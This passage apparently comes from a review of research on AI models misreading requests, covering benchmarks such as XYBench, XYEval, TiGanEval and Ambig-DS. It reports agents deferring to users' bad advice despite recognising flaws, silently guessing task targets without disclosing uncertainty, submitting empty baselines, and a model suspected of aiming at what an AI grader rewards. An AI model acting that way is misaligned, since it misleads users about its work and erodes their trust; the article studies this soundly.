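A misread design question would most likely fall in the last row. That row makes up about 21% of all conversations (42.0% × 49.7%), but it covers every kind of misunderstanding that follows a vague request. Vague requests were normal. The most common score for precise wording was 2, near the bottom of the scale, although people wrote more precisely when the stakes were higher.

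#### Which repairs worked

Users actively tried to fix the problem in 78.7% of conversations with friction. Most often they made a direct repair, such as correcting the model or supplying missing information, and 61.8% of those conversations had a productive outcome. The rate was slightly higher, at 67.1%, when users asked questions to find out whether there was a misunderstanding. Among more specific moves, challenging the model's reasoning had the highest rate of productive outcomes (81.5%), followed by asking for something simpler (80.3%) and correcting a factual error (76.8%).

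Rewording the request was less successful than challenging the model, but only 19.8% of cases ended unproductively, and the rest were productive or mixed. Illingworth (2026), in *I Scold My AI. I Would Fail A Student For That*, therefore overstates the difference in concluding that challenging the model fixes a broken conversation and rewriting the prompt does not. Shao and colleagues also didn't assign repairs at random. People may challenge a model's reasoning when they know the subject well, and they might have reached a good outcome anyway.

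The results suggest that the engineer would do better to reply "I'm asking which approach to take, so don't write the code yet" than to rephrase "How should we build it?" That reply corrects the misreading, which a rephrased question may not do because it can still be read either way. Shao and colleagues did not test this case.

The model's labels may also be less accurate than the decimal places suggest. For each attribute, the researchers compared the model's labels with their own on ten public conversations. The two sets initially agreed 56% of the time, and the researchers revised the model's instructions until the labels matched on all ten. They did not report how accurate the final labels were on other conversations.

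### Weak design is a different problem

A model can understand that someone wants a design and still produce a bad one. *From What to How* (He, Chen and Cao, 2026) tested this with 30 small Java projects, including systems for a cinema, a library and an airline. Each project came with a description of the business, three to six requirements, 15 to 31 tests and two design documents. One document was a class diagram, which lists the parts of a program, what each can do and how they relate. The other was a code skeleton, which has the structure in place but leaves the main functions empty.

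Seven models wrote code for each project under five conditions. They received the description and requirements either alone or with a list of function names, the class diagram, the skeleton, or both design documents. Each model made ten attempts per condition, and an attempt succeeded only if it passed every test. The models struggled to write correct code when they had no design or only the class diagram. They made better use of the skeleton, which leaves the fewest decisions open.

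He and colleagues also measured how far the code departed from their design by checking whether its classes and functions had the same names as theirs. A mismatch could mean that the design was worse or only that it was different. The class diagrams that the models drew themselves are more revealing. Two of the researchers compared these with their own, allowing for synonyms. The models were good at identifying which classes a program needed, with scores of up to 0.85 out of 1, but had more trouble deciding what each class should do and how the classes should relate. In the rate limiter example, a model might correctly include customers and counters but give each server its own counter when the servers should share one.

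None of this shows that models misread questions, because the instructions stated whether to produce code or a diagram, set out the steps and specified the format. A model that returned a poor diagram had been told to return a diagram, so asking the user which one they wanted would not have improved it. A model could also do well on all 30 projects and still respond with a class when an engineer wanted advice.

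A silent misreading does more harm when the model is weak at design, because the code may hide bad design decisions. It is less clear how weak today's models are, because the seven models tested were versions of DeepSeek R1, Qwen2.5 and GPT, and the first two families are well behind the current leaders.

### Complaints about GPT-6.2 Astra

Some users of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, say that a more capable model doesn't necessarily have a better sense of what people want. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles with "what did the user want me to do". Mowshowitz adds that it often does more than the task requires and that most feedback has been negative. These reports come from a reviewer and from users who chose to comment, so they can't establish how often Astra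 misreads requests or whether it does so more than other models.

Statements from OpenAI partly support the complaint. Sam Altman, the chief executive, called the models very smart but said the company had more to do on "making the models nice to work with", which could refer to misread requests or equally to tone or formatting. Noam Brown, a researcher there, called Astra amazing and said it surpasses the best human intelligence in some domains. Both men have a product to promote, and Brown's praise is compatible with the complaint because it concerns how well Astra solves problems.

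Mowshowitz quotes a more favourable result from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Astra scored 37.6% on the alignment part of the GDPx benchmark, about four times the previous best of 9.3%, set by Claude Fable 5.2. SemiAnalysis attributes much of the gain to healthcare and insurance tasks in which Astra asks for permission before acting. Mowshowitz doubts that such scores measure alignment well.

If the model asked for permission first, the engineer could say that the team is still choosing a design. But a model can ask before taking a risky step in an insurance claim and still assume that "How should we build it?" calls for code. Mowshowitz suspects that Astra aims for what an AI grader would reward, which a model could do while understanding the user, so the complaints may also have another cause. Testing whether Astra misreads design questions more often than other models would require recording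 what kind of answer each user wanted, then giving the same questions to several models.

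## Requests that name a method which does not serve the goal

A model can read a question correctly and still fail the person who asked it if the question is about a method that won't get them what they want. The standard example is a developer who asks, "How do I parse XML with a regular expression?" XML is a text format that puts each piece of data between an opening and a closing tag. A regular expression is a pattern for finding text of a certain shape. The developer wants to get data out of a file, and a regular expression is a poor way to do that because an XML tag can contain another tag of the same name.

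Suppose the file describes a wheel that contains a spoke: `<part>wheel<part>spoke</part></part>`. A pattern that takes everything from `<part>` to the next `</part>` stops at the spoke's closing tag and returns `wheel<part>spoke`. A pattern that runs to the last `</part>` gets this line right, but it returns two consecutive wheels as a single part. The developer can keep patching the pattern, but a basic regular expression cannot count how many tags are open. An XML parser is a ready-made tool for reading the format, and it tracks the open tags.

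This is an XY problem, where X is the goal (the data) and Y is the method (the regular expression). The reference page *XY Problem* traces the idea to Usenet and IRC help channels of the early 2000s and to Eric Raymond, who in 2001 advised people seeking technical help to describe their goal, not just the step they were stuck on.

The engineer who asked "How should we build it?" may have wanted design advice and received code. The developer, by contrast, plainly asked an implementation question, and a model that replies with a pattern has read the question correctly. But the developer's goal requires a design answer that recommends a parser and explains why. Asking the developer which kind of answer they want wouldn't reveal this, since they would say they want the pattern.

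On Abbaschian's definition there has been no misunderstanding, because the model has reconstructed the meaning the developer sought to communicate. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) disagree in *XYEval*, a Google DeepMind study. They use Shannon and Weaver's model of communication, which separates whether symbols arrive intact, convey the desired meaning and have the desired effect. They see an XY problem as a failure of both meaning and effect. They are clearly right about the effect, but their claim about meaning is weaker, since the developer did mean to ask for a pattern and the mistake lies in the developer's plan.

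### XYBench

XYBench tests whether models notice when someone asks about a method that won't achieve their goal, and whether they steer the person towards a better one. Akhila Yerukola and colleagues built it at the research institute Ai2, with partners at Carnegie Mellon, NVIDIA and Johns Hopkins. Ai2's announcement, *XYBench* (Wiggers, 2026), gives an example from baking. Someone asks how to thicken frosting that keeps sliding off their cupcakes, when the real problem is that the cupcakes are still too warm.

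Every statement in a question like this can be true, so checking facts won't expose the mistake. The mistake is in how the person divides up the problem and which method they choose. According to PyTorchKR's *XYBench* (2026), a detailed summary in Korean, 42.8% of the Stack Overflow questions came from people who had fixed on an unsuitable approach from the start, and 31.5% came from people who didn't know a concept they needed.

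The 8,115 questions come from four sources:

| Source | Questions | Origin | Human answers for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 1,557 | Real programming questions on which somebody had mentioned the "XY problem" | Up to four each |
| Stack Exchange | 184 | Real questions from 17 sites, on subjects such as electronics and Unix | Yes |
| Hand-picked | 102 | Recent questions about cooking, DIY, sewing and similar subjects | One each |
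| WikiHow | 6,272 | Questions that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote from how-to articles | None |

More than three-quarters of the questions are therefore synthetic. For each one, Claude picked a step that beginners often get wrong, with serious results, and wrote a question that someone making that mistake might ask. It removed clues that gave away the goal and added circumstances that made the request sound natural, such as not wanting to waste expensive icing sugar.

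For the Stack Overflow and Stack Exchange questions, Claude worked out the stated request and the underlying goal from the accepted answer and the three highest-scoring answers. GPT-5 then judged whether addressing the stated request or the goal would help more, and the researchers dropped questions where addressing the stated request was enough. They also reworded the questions slightly, in case models had memorised the originals.

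The labels are more accurate for the real questions from Stack Overflow than for the synthetic ones from WikiHow. Human checkers found all five labels correct for 84.0% of 100 sampled Stack Overflow questions, but for only 68.5% of 400 sampled WikiHow questions. In the WikiHow sample, the label for the stated request was correct only 72.3% of the time. When that label is wrong, a score for how well a model identified the goal behind the request means little, so the Stack Overflow results deserve more trust.

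#### What the models did

Yerukola and colleagues look for three parts in a response: a solution to the stated request (or a refusal if the request is impossible), an explanation of why the request doesn't suit the goal, and a solution to the goal itself. For the XML question, these would be a pattern, a warning that it breaks on nested tags, and instructions for using a parser. Models write long answers with many alternatives, and sometimes call one method the best while recommending another, so the researchers split each answer into smaller units for grading. They record both whether the solution to the goal appears and whether the answer centres on it.

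On the Stack Overflow questions, the five models tested included a solution that served the goal in 59% to 71% of answers, but centred on it in 35% to 41%. The highest-scoring human answers centred on it 55% of the time. Roughly a fifth to a third of the models' answers must therefore have mentioned the better method without making it the main advice. A developer who copies the first block of code from such an answer would get the method they asked about, which does not serve their goal.

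When the models were given two answers to choose from, they picked the one centred on the goal 71% to 84% of the time. The researchers take this as evidence that models can recognise the better answer but fail to write it. That is plausible, but choosing an answer is also easier than writing one, because one of the options reveals the goal. GPT-5 had also been used to remove questions for which it preferred the literal answer, which would raise the rate for any model with similar preferences.

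Adding a line that asked the model to correct any misconception in the question raised the share of answers that identified the mistake by 10 to 22 percentage points, but it hardly changed what the answers centred on. Models more often explained why a regular expression is a bad idea but still built their answer around one.

### XYEval

An agent has an advantage over a chatbot here, because it can open the files, run the tests and discover that a suggested method fails. Wu and colleagues tested whether agents use this advantage. They took tasks from six existing benchmarks, added a misleading suggestion to each, and left the rest of the task and its grading unchanged. (They also swap the letters, so that X is the method and Y the goal.)

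On five of the benchmarks, a model that had seen the correct solution wrote the suggestion as a confident opinion beginning with "I think". One suggestion, about a bug in the website framework Django, was to clean up user names in the login forms. It described the validators, where the bug was, as working as designed. Since the suggestion was only an opinion, it did not change the original task or its correct solution.

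The researchers measured the damage as a relative change in score:

Δ = (*S*′ − *S*) / *S*

where *S* is the score on the original tasks and *S*′ the score with misleading suggestions. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 60 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, but only 32 with the suggestions. Its relative change was (32 − 60) / 60, or −46.7%, the largest drop in the study.

| Tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
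|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | −11.2% | −22.7% | −26.5% | −37.2% | −25.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | −16.1% | −20.5% | −10.5% | −9.2% | −10.9% |
| SWE-bench Pro (longer software tasks) | −16.2% | −16.5% | +2.4% | −20.3% | −30.8% |
| Terminal-Bench (command line) | −9.1% | −24.2% | −20.0% | −34.4% | −46.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | −8.7% | −15.9% | −6.3% | −11.6% | −11.2% |
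| MCP-Atlas (finding facts with tools) | −6.0% | −20.6% | −17.8% | −18.0% | −26.2% |

Claude Opus 4.8 lost the least on three of the six benchmarks, but on SWE-bench Verified it lost more than any of the Gemini models. The comparison isn't quite fair because the models didn't all receive the same suggestions. On Terminal-Bench, each Gemini model received suggestions it had written itself, while Claude and GPT-5.5 received suggestions written by Gemini 3.5 Flash. All five models now have successors.

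The suggestions seem to have caused the drops. Of the 500 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified, 298 already contained a suggestion from the person reporting the bug, so the researchers separated each report into facts and advice and replaced only the advice. When they put the original advice back into the rewritten reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 76.6%, almost the same as its 77.2% on the untouched reports. With misleading advice, it scored 68.8%.

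Wu and colleagues also measured how often a model that received a suggestion failed tasks it had originally solved. They say this isolates the effect of bad advice, but it probably exaggerates that effect, because an agent that solves a hard task once may fail it the next time by chance. Claude Opus 4.8 failed 25.5% of the Terminal-Bench tasks it had solved before, but its overall score fell by only 9.1%, so it must have solved a good number of tasks it had previously failed. Misleading advice is unlikely to account for many of those, so the change in overall score is the safer figure.

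#### Customers who insist

τ²-bench uses simulated customers, so the researchers could vary how hard a customer was to persuade. In the standard version, the customer says confidently that some irrelevant step will solve everything, such as upgrading to business class, but gives way if the agent advises against it. In the harder version, the customer accepts the agent's advice only after a full explanation.

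The three Gemini models generally did slightly worse with the demanding customer than with the easygoing one, but most of the drop in performance had already appeared with the easygoing customer. For airline customers, the drop grew from 47.6% to 52.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, or two more failures in 50 tasks, and didn't change for Gemini 3.7 Flash. For retail customers, Gemini 3.5 Flash did slightly better with the demanding customer.

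Preparing the agents for insistent customers made a larger difference. When the agents were instructed to expect insistence, explain politely why the step wouldn't help and stay on the real problem, the airline drop shrank to 28.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 15.6% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The instruction didn't always work. One airline customer whose flight had already landed demanded compensation and asked, "Are you calling me a liar?" The agent knew that the policy forbade a refund but transferred the customer to a human, which didn't help.

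#### A general warning

The researchers also tried a general warning about XY problems, which told the agent to identify the true goal and evaluate suggestions critically. It worked well on some benchmarks and hardly at all on others. On Terminal-Bench, it reduced the drop for Gemini 3.1 Pro from 46.7% to 18.3% and removed the drop for Gemini 3.7 Flash. On τ²-bench, it reduced the drop for Gemini 3.5 Flash from 37.2% to 20.1%. On SWE-bench Verified, the drop for Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at about 11%.

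For comparison, the researchers quoted the misleading suggestion in the agent's instructions and told the agent not to follow it. This removed nearly all of the loss for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. On Humanity's Last Exam, all three Gemini models scored more than 11% above their original results, since learning that a line of thought is wrong is a hint. Developers could not write this instruction in practice, because they would need to know in advance what the user will get wrong.

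Every test of the general warning included a bad suggestion. The results therefore don't show whether a warned agent would also reject good ones.

#### Misreading or deference

In XYEval, unlike in the XML question, the message still describes the whole task but adds some bad advice, so the agent doesn't have to infer the goal from a badly chosen question. An agent that follows the advice may have mistaken an opinion for an order, believed the advice, or deferred to the user despite knowing the advice was wrong. The score is the same in all three cases, so a drop in XYEval doesn't measure misreading.

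The agents' logs help somewhat in telling these apart. Wu and colleagues had a model look for places where an agent followed a misleading suggestion, and sorted them by apparent reason. In 53.5% to 89.3% of cases, depending on the model, the agent had accepted the suggestion as fact without examining it. Less often, agents deferred openly, either by appealing to the user's authority (2.1% to 9.8% of cases) or by voicing doubts but complying (2.1% to 19.0%, with Claude Opus 4.8 the highest). Some agents did misread the advice as a change to the task. One was "fairly confident" that the user's addition overrode the original requirements.

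Deference was more visible in customer service. In their reasoning, the Gemini agents recognised the flaw in the customer's idea, or the policy that ruled it out, in 92.1% of conversations on average. With the easygoing customer, they then failed to mention the problem in 23.0% to 33.8% of those conversations.

Agents that complied usually did so early, and most of them failed, while most of those that disagreed with the user succeeded. Task difficulty may explain some of this difference, because an agent that finds a problem easy is more likely both to recognize bad advice and to solve the problem. Agents could also recover by running tests and correcting their work, which is why Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 50.2% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks and Gemini 3.5 Flash 60.6% when explicitly told to follow the user's suggestions exactly.

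### Requirements the user does not know about

Sometimes the method a user names is reasonable but incomplete, for reasons the user can't see. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) gives the example of an online shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks an agent to "Add a retry module to pay again". The shop's records show that most of the timed-out payments had gone through and only the confirmation was lost. An agent that does just what the owner asked will charge those customers twice. A retry can still be part of the solution if the agent first checks whether the customer has already paid.

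The researchers read 100 real sessions from SWE-chat, the collection of coding logs described earlier, and found that 56% of the first instructions left out something that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later, 52% could have been inferred from the project or from errors that had already appeared.

To test whether agents make such inferences, the researchers built a benchmark called TiGanEval, with 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks. Each task has five requirements that a computer can check, and an agent succeeds only if it meets all five. The first instruction covers at most two of them, and none in 39% of tasks. The agent can find every missing requirement in the project's files and records or by running experiments. It can also ask the simulated user, who knows only part of what the task requires. If the work falls short, the user reports a visible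 consequence, such as a customer who has paid twice, and the agent can try again. It can make up to four submissions.

Each model worked under three conditions. In the first, the agent treated the instruction as complete and did nothing beyond it. In the second, the agent treated the same instruction as evidence of what the user needed and looked for needs it left out. In the third, the agent was equally free to look beyond the instruction and also received all five requirements in writing.

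Among the eight strongest models, success on the first submission ranged from 60.9% to 82.8% with full requirements and from 3.1% to 28.1% with the partial instruction. Each model's success rate fell by 53 to 67 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, fell from 64.1% to 10.9%. These drops exaggerate how much worse the work was, because a submission had to meet all five requirements to succeed. The share of requirements met fell by 23 to 43 points, and Kimi K3 still met 68.8% of them on its first try with the partial instruction, compared with 92.2% with the full list.

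Treating the instruction as evidence raised the share of requirements that all of these models met on the first submission by 16 to 34 percentage points over literal execution. Reports from the user also helped, but the models tended to fix the incident the user described and miss the rule behind it. After a report, they fixed the problem in the next submission 45% of the time and in the one after that 15% of the time. In the remaining 40% of cases, they fixed it in neither submission, although they could usually meet the same requirement when they had it in writing.

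Planning before coding forces an agent to think about design, but it did not raise the success rate of any of the three models tested. Kimi K3's rate fell from 21.9% to 17.2% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's from 25.0% to 21.9%, while GPT-5.6 Luna's stayed at 3.1%. The agents often stopped investigating too early and then carried out a plan that covered only part of the task, so a model can produce a design first and still miss its purpose.

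Few of the failures were XY problems in the strict sense. Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts and assigned each a main cause. In 10, the agent acted on the user's mistaken belief even though the records contradicted it. More often, it replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own (25) or ran a check that revealed the problem but never fixed it (21). In another 24, it broke down, for instance by repeating the same call. So TiGanEval mainly tests how well agents investigate a project. Its low scores don't show that models take users too literally, although the gain from treating instructions as evidence suggests that taking them literally does lower scores somewhat.

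### The case for answering literally

The developer who asks for a regular expression may have a good reason. They might be searching a huge log on a machine where they can't install anything, pulling a single number out of a file whose layout never changes, or doing an exercise on regular expressions. People leave out such reasons because they seem irrelevant, take too long to explain or involve confidential work. Helpers on programming forums often annoy people by assuming that every odd question is an XY problem. Someone who does need the pattern has to justify the request before anyone will help, and others who later search for the same thing find only advice to do something else.

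XYBench and XYEval can't measure how often models would wrongly question a good method, because they include only requests in which the method or suggestion is bad. A model that questioned every method a user named would lose no points for it on either test. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten requests that name a method is an XY problem, and that a model detects 80% of these but also wrongly flags 20% of the others. In 100 requests, it would redirect 8 people who needed it and 18 who didn't, so more than two-thirds of its redirections would be unwanted.

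The human answers in XYBench also give some support to literal replies. Someone had raised the XY problem on every Stack Overflow question in the set, yet 45% of the highest-scoring answers did not centre on the goal. Voters may have been wrong, or they may have searched for the stated question and found a direct answer more useful than the original asker would have. An answer that gives the pattern first and then recommends a parser isn't obviously worse for everyone. The figure of 35% to 41% measures only whether a model's answers centre on the goal, so it shouldn't be read as a failure rate of about 60%.

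Models can also read too much into what people write. In *Born Pragmatic, Trained to Hallucinate?*, Li, Tian and colleagues tested nine models on more than 3,000 examples designed to separate literal from implied meaning. The models were consistently less accurate when the literal meaning was the right one. This suggests that training models to look harder for hidden goals could make them misread requests that are meant literally, although the examples were not requests for a bad method.

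An agent also has to consider whether the choice of method belongs to the user. In one of XYEval's retail conversations, a customer wants to change the colour of some T-shirts, then says, "Let's just cancel the order instead." The agent explains that it will refund $2,772.44, the customer confirms, and the agent cancels the order. The benchmark counts this as a failure because the simulated customer mistakenly believed that cancelling would solve the problem. A real customer who said and confirmed the same thing might have changed their mind, and many would be furious if the agent refused. The agent could have mentioned that it could still change the colour, then let the customer choose.

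The same applies to code. If the developer asks for a pattern and the agent installs a parser without saying so, it has overruled the developer's decision. The developer may find out only when the parser fails on the machine where the code has to run. The exchange about file-name prefixes in SWE-Journey went better because the model explained the alternative and waited.

The more damage a literal answer could do, the earlier a model should raise its doubts. For the XML question, it can supply the pattern, explain that nested tags will break it and show how to use a parser instead. A developer who already knew this loses a few seconds. In the payment case, the agent should speak up before it changes anything, because a working retry could charge real customers twice. Medicine can require still more caution. Sambara, Pu and colleagues write in *MedRedFlag* that when a patient's question rests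 on a false assumption, safe practice is typically to address the assumption and then respond to the patient's underlying situation instead of the original question.

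## Tests in which the objective is left unclear

A user can also leave out what the work is for. The agent must then choose an aim before it can start, and it may choose the wrong one without telling anybody. *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) tested this in data science. In its tasks, an agent gets a table or a set of files, trains a statistical model on the data, and submits predictions for new cases. It first needs to know what to predict (the *prediction target*) and which score the predictions should maximise (the success measure). The researchers removed one of these from each task's instructions, the target in 51 tasks and the success measure in 61. Each ambiguous task has a clear version, and the original scoring program grades both.

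The user wants a file of predictions however these tasks are read, so they are not design questions in the usual form. But what to predict and what counts as success are design decisions, much as the engineer's team has to decide whether "each customer" means an account, an access key or a network address. Ambig-DS therefore tests whether agents notice that such a decision is still open before they start building, but not whether they would recognise a request for advice.

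### How the researchers hid the aim

One task is to forecast how many bicycles people will hire each hour. In the clear version, the instructions are to predict the `count` column in the training table. In the ambiguous version, the researchers renamed that column `val_1`, added a decoy called `val_2`, and changed the instructions to refer to a "value". They also replaced informative names such as `humidity` with codes such as `f_07`, and named the answer column `prediction`.

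The decoy had to look as plausible as the real target, so they built it from the same numbers:

1. They picked the columns that were least related to the real target.
2. They put those columns on a common scale and added them up, which gave each row a score.
3. They gave the row with the lowest score the lowest value of the real target, the next row the next value, and so on.
4. They added noise until a standard statistical model could predict the decoy about as well as the real target.

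Suppose three hours had 10, 50 and 200 hires, and the scores ranked the third hour lowest and the first highest. Before any noise, the decoy values would be 200, 50 and 10. Both columns contain the same values, so comparing their averages or ranges won't show which is the decoy. The fourth step worked less well for some tasks, and in 7 of the 51, one column remained noticeably easier to predict. Still, the six methods the researchers tried for guessing the real target, including asking strong language models, had accuracies of 49% to 63%, and none was reliably better than chance.

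In another task, the agent has to decide whether an aerial photograph contains a cactus. The clear instructions name the success measure as the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random photograph with a cactus gets a higher predicted probability than a random one without. The ambiguous instructions differ only in wording. They mention just "a standard evaluation procedure for this task", so the agent can't tell whether to submit probabilities or yes-or-no answers. The choice matters because two photographs that both get a "yes" count as tied, even if the agent's statistical model gave one a much higher probability.

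The five models tested were Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 Nano, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Each agent worked under three conditions: full instructions, ambiguous instructions, and ambiguous instructions with a chance to ask one question. In the third condition, the agent could look through the data before building anything, then write a question of up to 50 words or "NONE". Claude Haiku 4.6, which had the missing information, answered truthfully but only on the exact point raised.

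### When the target was unclear

For the target tasks, the score measures how far an agent got from a simple baseline towards the best known result:

score = max((*p* − *b*) / (*g* − *b*), 0)

where *p* is the agent's performance, *b* the baseline and *g* the best known performance. The table gives averages over the 51 tasks, with failed runs counted as zero.

| Model | Score, full instructions | Score, unclear target | Score, one question allowed | Wrong target, unclear | Wrong target, one question allowed |
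|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 43% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 47% | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 59% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 39% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 63% | 24% |

The loss of 0.10 to 0.29 came mostly from choosing the wrong target. When the target was unclear, submissions that predicted the intended target averaged 0.70 to 0.85, while those that predicted something else averaged 0.13 to 0.17.

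Nothing in the files reveals the right column, so an agent that simply picks one will be wrong about half the time, which makes the wrong-target rates of 39% to 63% less damning. GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were wrong more often than that, which is possible because an agent can also invent a third target. In the bike-sharing task, Gemini 3 Flash treated `val_1` and `val_2` as hires by casual and registered customers, added them together and predicted the total. The researchers had removed those two categories from the files, so the model was probably drawing on what it had learned about this well-known dataset in training. Its score fell from 0.937 to 0.692, and returned to 0.937 when it could ask.

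Stoisser and colleagues had a language model check each agent's working and final message for any acknowledgement that it was guessing. The ambiguity was explicitly noted in the working in 64% of runs with Gemini 3 Flash, 42% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 30% with GPT-5.4, but almost never with the other two models. Only GPT-5.4's final messages ever invited the user to correct the choice, and they did so in 4% of runs.

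Gemini 3 Flash stated its choice of target in 75% of the remaining messages, so a user who knew the data could have caught a mistake. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in only 12%, and wrote the rest as if there had been no choice to make.

Letting models ask one question recovered 60% to 89% of the lost score, depending on the model. But GPT-5.4 asked a question in 94% of the ambiguous tasks and still predicted the wrong target in 24%, so it must sometimes have asked about something other than the target or failed to use the answer.

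### When the success measure was unclear

When the success measure was missing, the agents failed in two ways. Some built a proper statistical model, but for a different objective. Others submitted an empty baseline, such as a copy of the sample file or the same prediction for every case. Each pair of percentages in the table gives the rate without a question, then the rate with one question allowed.

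| Model | Score, full instructions | Score, unclear measure | Score, one question allowed | Pursued another objective | Submitted an empty baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 5% → 0% | 11% → 11% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 13% → 0% | 49% → 46% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 18% → 0% | 21% → 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 13% → 3% | 33% → 33% |
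| GPT-5.4 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 11% → 0% | 8% → 11% |

In one task, models predict which requests for a free pizza will succeed. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted zeros and ones when probabilities would have scored better on the hidden measure. Its score fell from 0.589 to 0.340, but rose to 0.609 when it could ask questions.

Scores fell by 0.04 to 0.09, less than in the target tasks. The two sets of tasks come from different benchmarks and use different scales, so the difference doesn't show that an unclear target is worse than an unclear measure.

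Stoisser and colleagues combine the two kinds of failure and report silent failure in 16% to 62% of runs. Much of that total may have little to do with ambiguity. Letting agents ask questions almost eliminated the pursuit of other objectives, but for four of the five models it changed the share of empty baselines by at most three percentage points. An agent that copies the sample file even when it can ask how success is measured probably has some other difficulty with the task. The breakdown covers only the ambiguous versions, so it doesn't show how often the same agents submitted empty baselines with full instructions.

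### How often the agents asked

The results so far come from a permissive prompt, which let agents ask one question or write "NONE". Stoisser and colleagues also tried a conservative prompt, which told agents to ask only if the instructions and data left the task unsolvable, and warned of a penalty for unnecessary questions. Each cell shows how often the agent asked when the task was ambiguous, then how often it asked when the task was clear, so a perfect agent would score 100 / 0.

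| Model | Target tasks, permissive | Target tasks, conservative | Measure tasks, permissive | Measure tasks, conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98 / 88 | 96 / 2 | 95 / 95 | 16 / 5 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 100 / 98 | 51 / 8 | 79 / 87 | 0 / 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 / 100 | 67 / 2 | 100 / 100 | 5 / 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98 / 51 | 94 / 0 | 100 / 33 | 70 / 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94 / 65 | 33 / 4 | 100 / 87 | 0 / 0 |

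With the permissive prompt, most agents asked questions both when information was missing and when it wasn't. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked questions on every task, and 88% of its questions on the clear target tasks were about style. Since asking carried no penalty, the high rates don't prove that the agents couldn't tell clear tasks from ambiguous ones.

The conservative prompt is more informative. With it, both larger and smaller Gemini models asked about nearly every unclear target and almost never about a clear one. When the success measure was missing, most agents stopped asking, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro still asked in most cases. Stoisser and colleagues conclude that agents can't reliably detect when to ask. Their results support this for the success measure, but the models differed widely on the target.

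There is little sign that the agents weighed up whether to ask about the measure. In the runs where they could not ask, four of the five models never mentioned in their working that the measure was missing, and Gemini 3 Flash hinted at it in 9% of runs. The agents may still have had a good reason not to ask. Without asking, they pursued the intended objective in 38% to 75% of runs, so a guess could have seemed better than the penalty for asking.

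### From constructed ambiguity to real requests

The wrong-target rates don't estimate how often agents misread requests in practice, because real users rarely hand over a table with two anonymous target columns. They use meaningful names, which make guessing easier, but they may also leave several things unclear at once. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from real use in its analysis of 16,596 sessions on a working agent platform. Among the sessions on which two judges agreed, 23.7% showed some mismatch between what the user wrote and what they wanted. That figure covers every kind of mismatch, including wrong details.

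The agents in Ambig-DS also had someone to ask who was always available and never mistaken. Zhang and colleagues simulated less helpful users, who run out of patience, reveal only part of what they want and sometimes change their minds without saying so. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the agent, a basic method of asking questions raised success in retail customer service from 49.9% to 67.6%. In an online shopping task, the same method raised success only from 52.5% to 54.8%, and a more elaborate method lowered success to 45.6%. The recovery in Ambig-DS is therefore probably larger than many agents would achieve with real people, although a real conversation would allow more than one question.

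In the ambiguous condition, nobody invited the agents to ask questions, and the target tasks ended with the instruction "You must run the code yourself and produce the file." An agent that stopped to ask would have scored zero, so it was sensible to commit to one reading. This is a better excuse for guessing than for failing to mention the uncertainty, since an agent could have submitted its file and said in its final message that it was unsure of the target.

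Ambig-DS predates GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, which were all on a Kotlin leaderboard of coding agents as of 20 November 2026, so its results don't show how they would behave. *AM-Bench* tested some models newer than those in Ambig-DS, including GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that average success fell from 76.5% with full instructions to 25.0% when the goal allowed several readings and 12.5% when the goal was missing. In one task, AM-Bench replaced a request to count the lines in a file with a request for a suitable summary. It still graded the result against the original request, so an agent could write a good summary and fail.

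### KWBench

Instructions can also specify what to produce without stating the problem it has to solve. Maloo (2026), in *KWBench*, tested whether models recognise that problem without a hint. The benchmark has 223 professional scenarios on subjects such as company takeovers, contract negotiations, pharmacy and office politics. Maloo based 185 of them on real incidents and adapted 38 from other benchmarks. The model gets a request, usually with documents, and can run code, so arithmetic shouldn't hold it back.

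In one scenario, a manager asks for the goals of a performance improvement plan, a document that sets out what an employee must do to keep their job. The employee is a skilled engineer whose behaviour has driven colleagues away. According to the case file, he also sued a former employer for wrongful termination and is the only person who understands three critical systems. In Maloo's view, these facts make the plan a legal document that has to hold up in court, and meeting its goals should depend on the engineer alone, because he could blame a missed team goal on hostile colleagues. All 16 models wrote a conventional plan, with goals such as taking part constructively in code reviews, and scored zero.

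#### Scoring and results

Each scenario has 15 yes-or-no criteria: five mandatory, five good to have and five ideal. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judges each criterion separately. An answer that fails any mandatory criterion scores zero. Otherwise,

score = 0.40 + 0.35*g* + 0.25*i*

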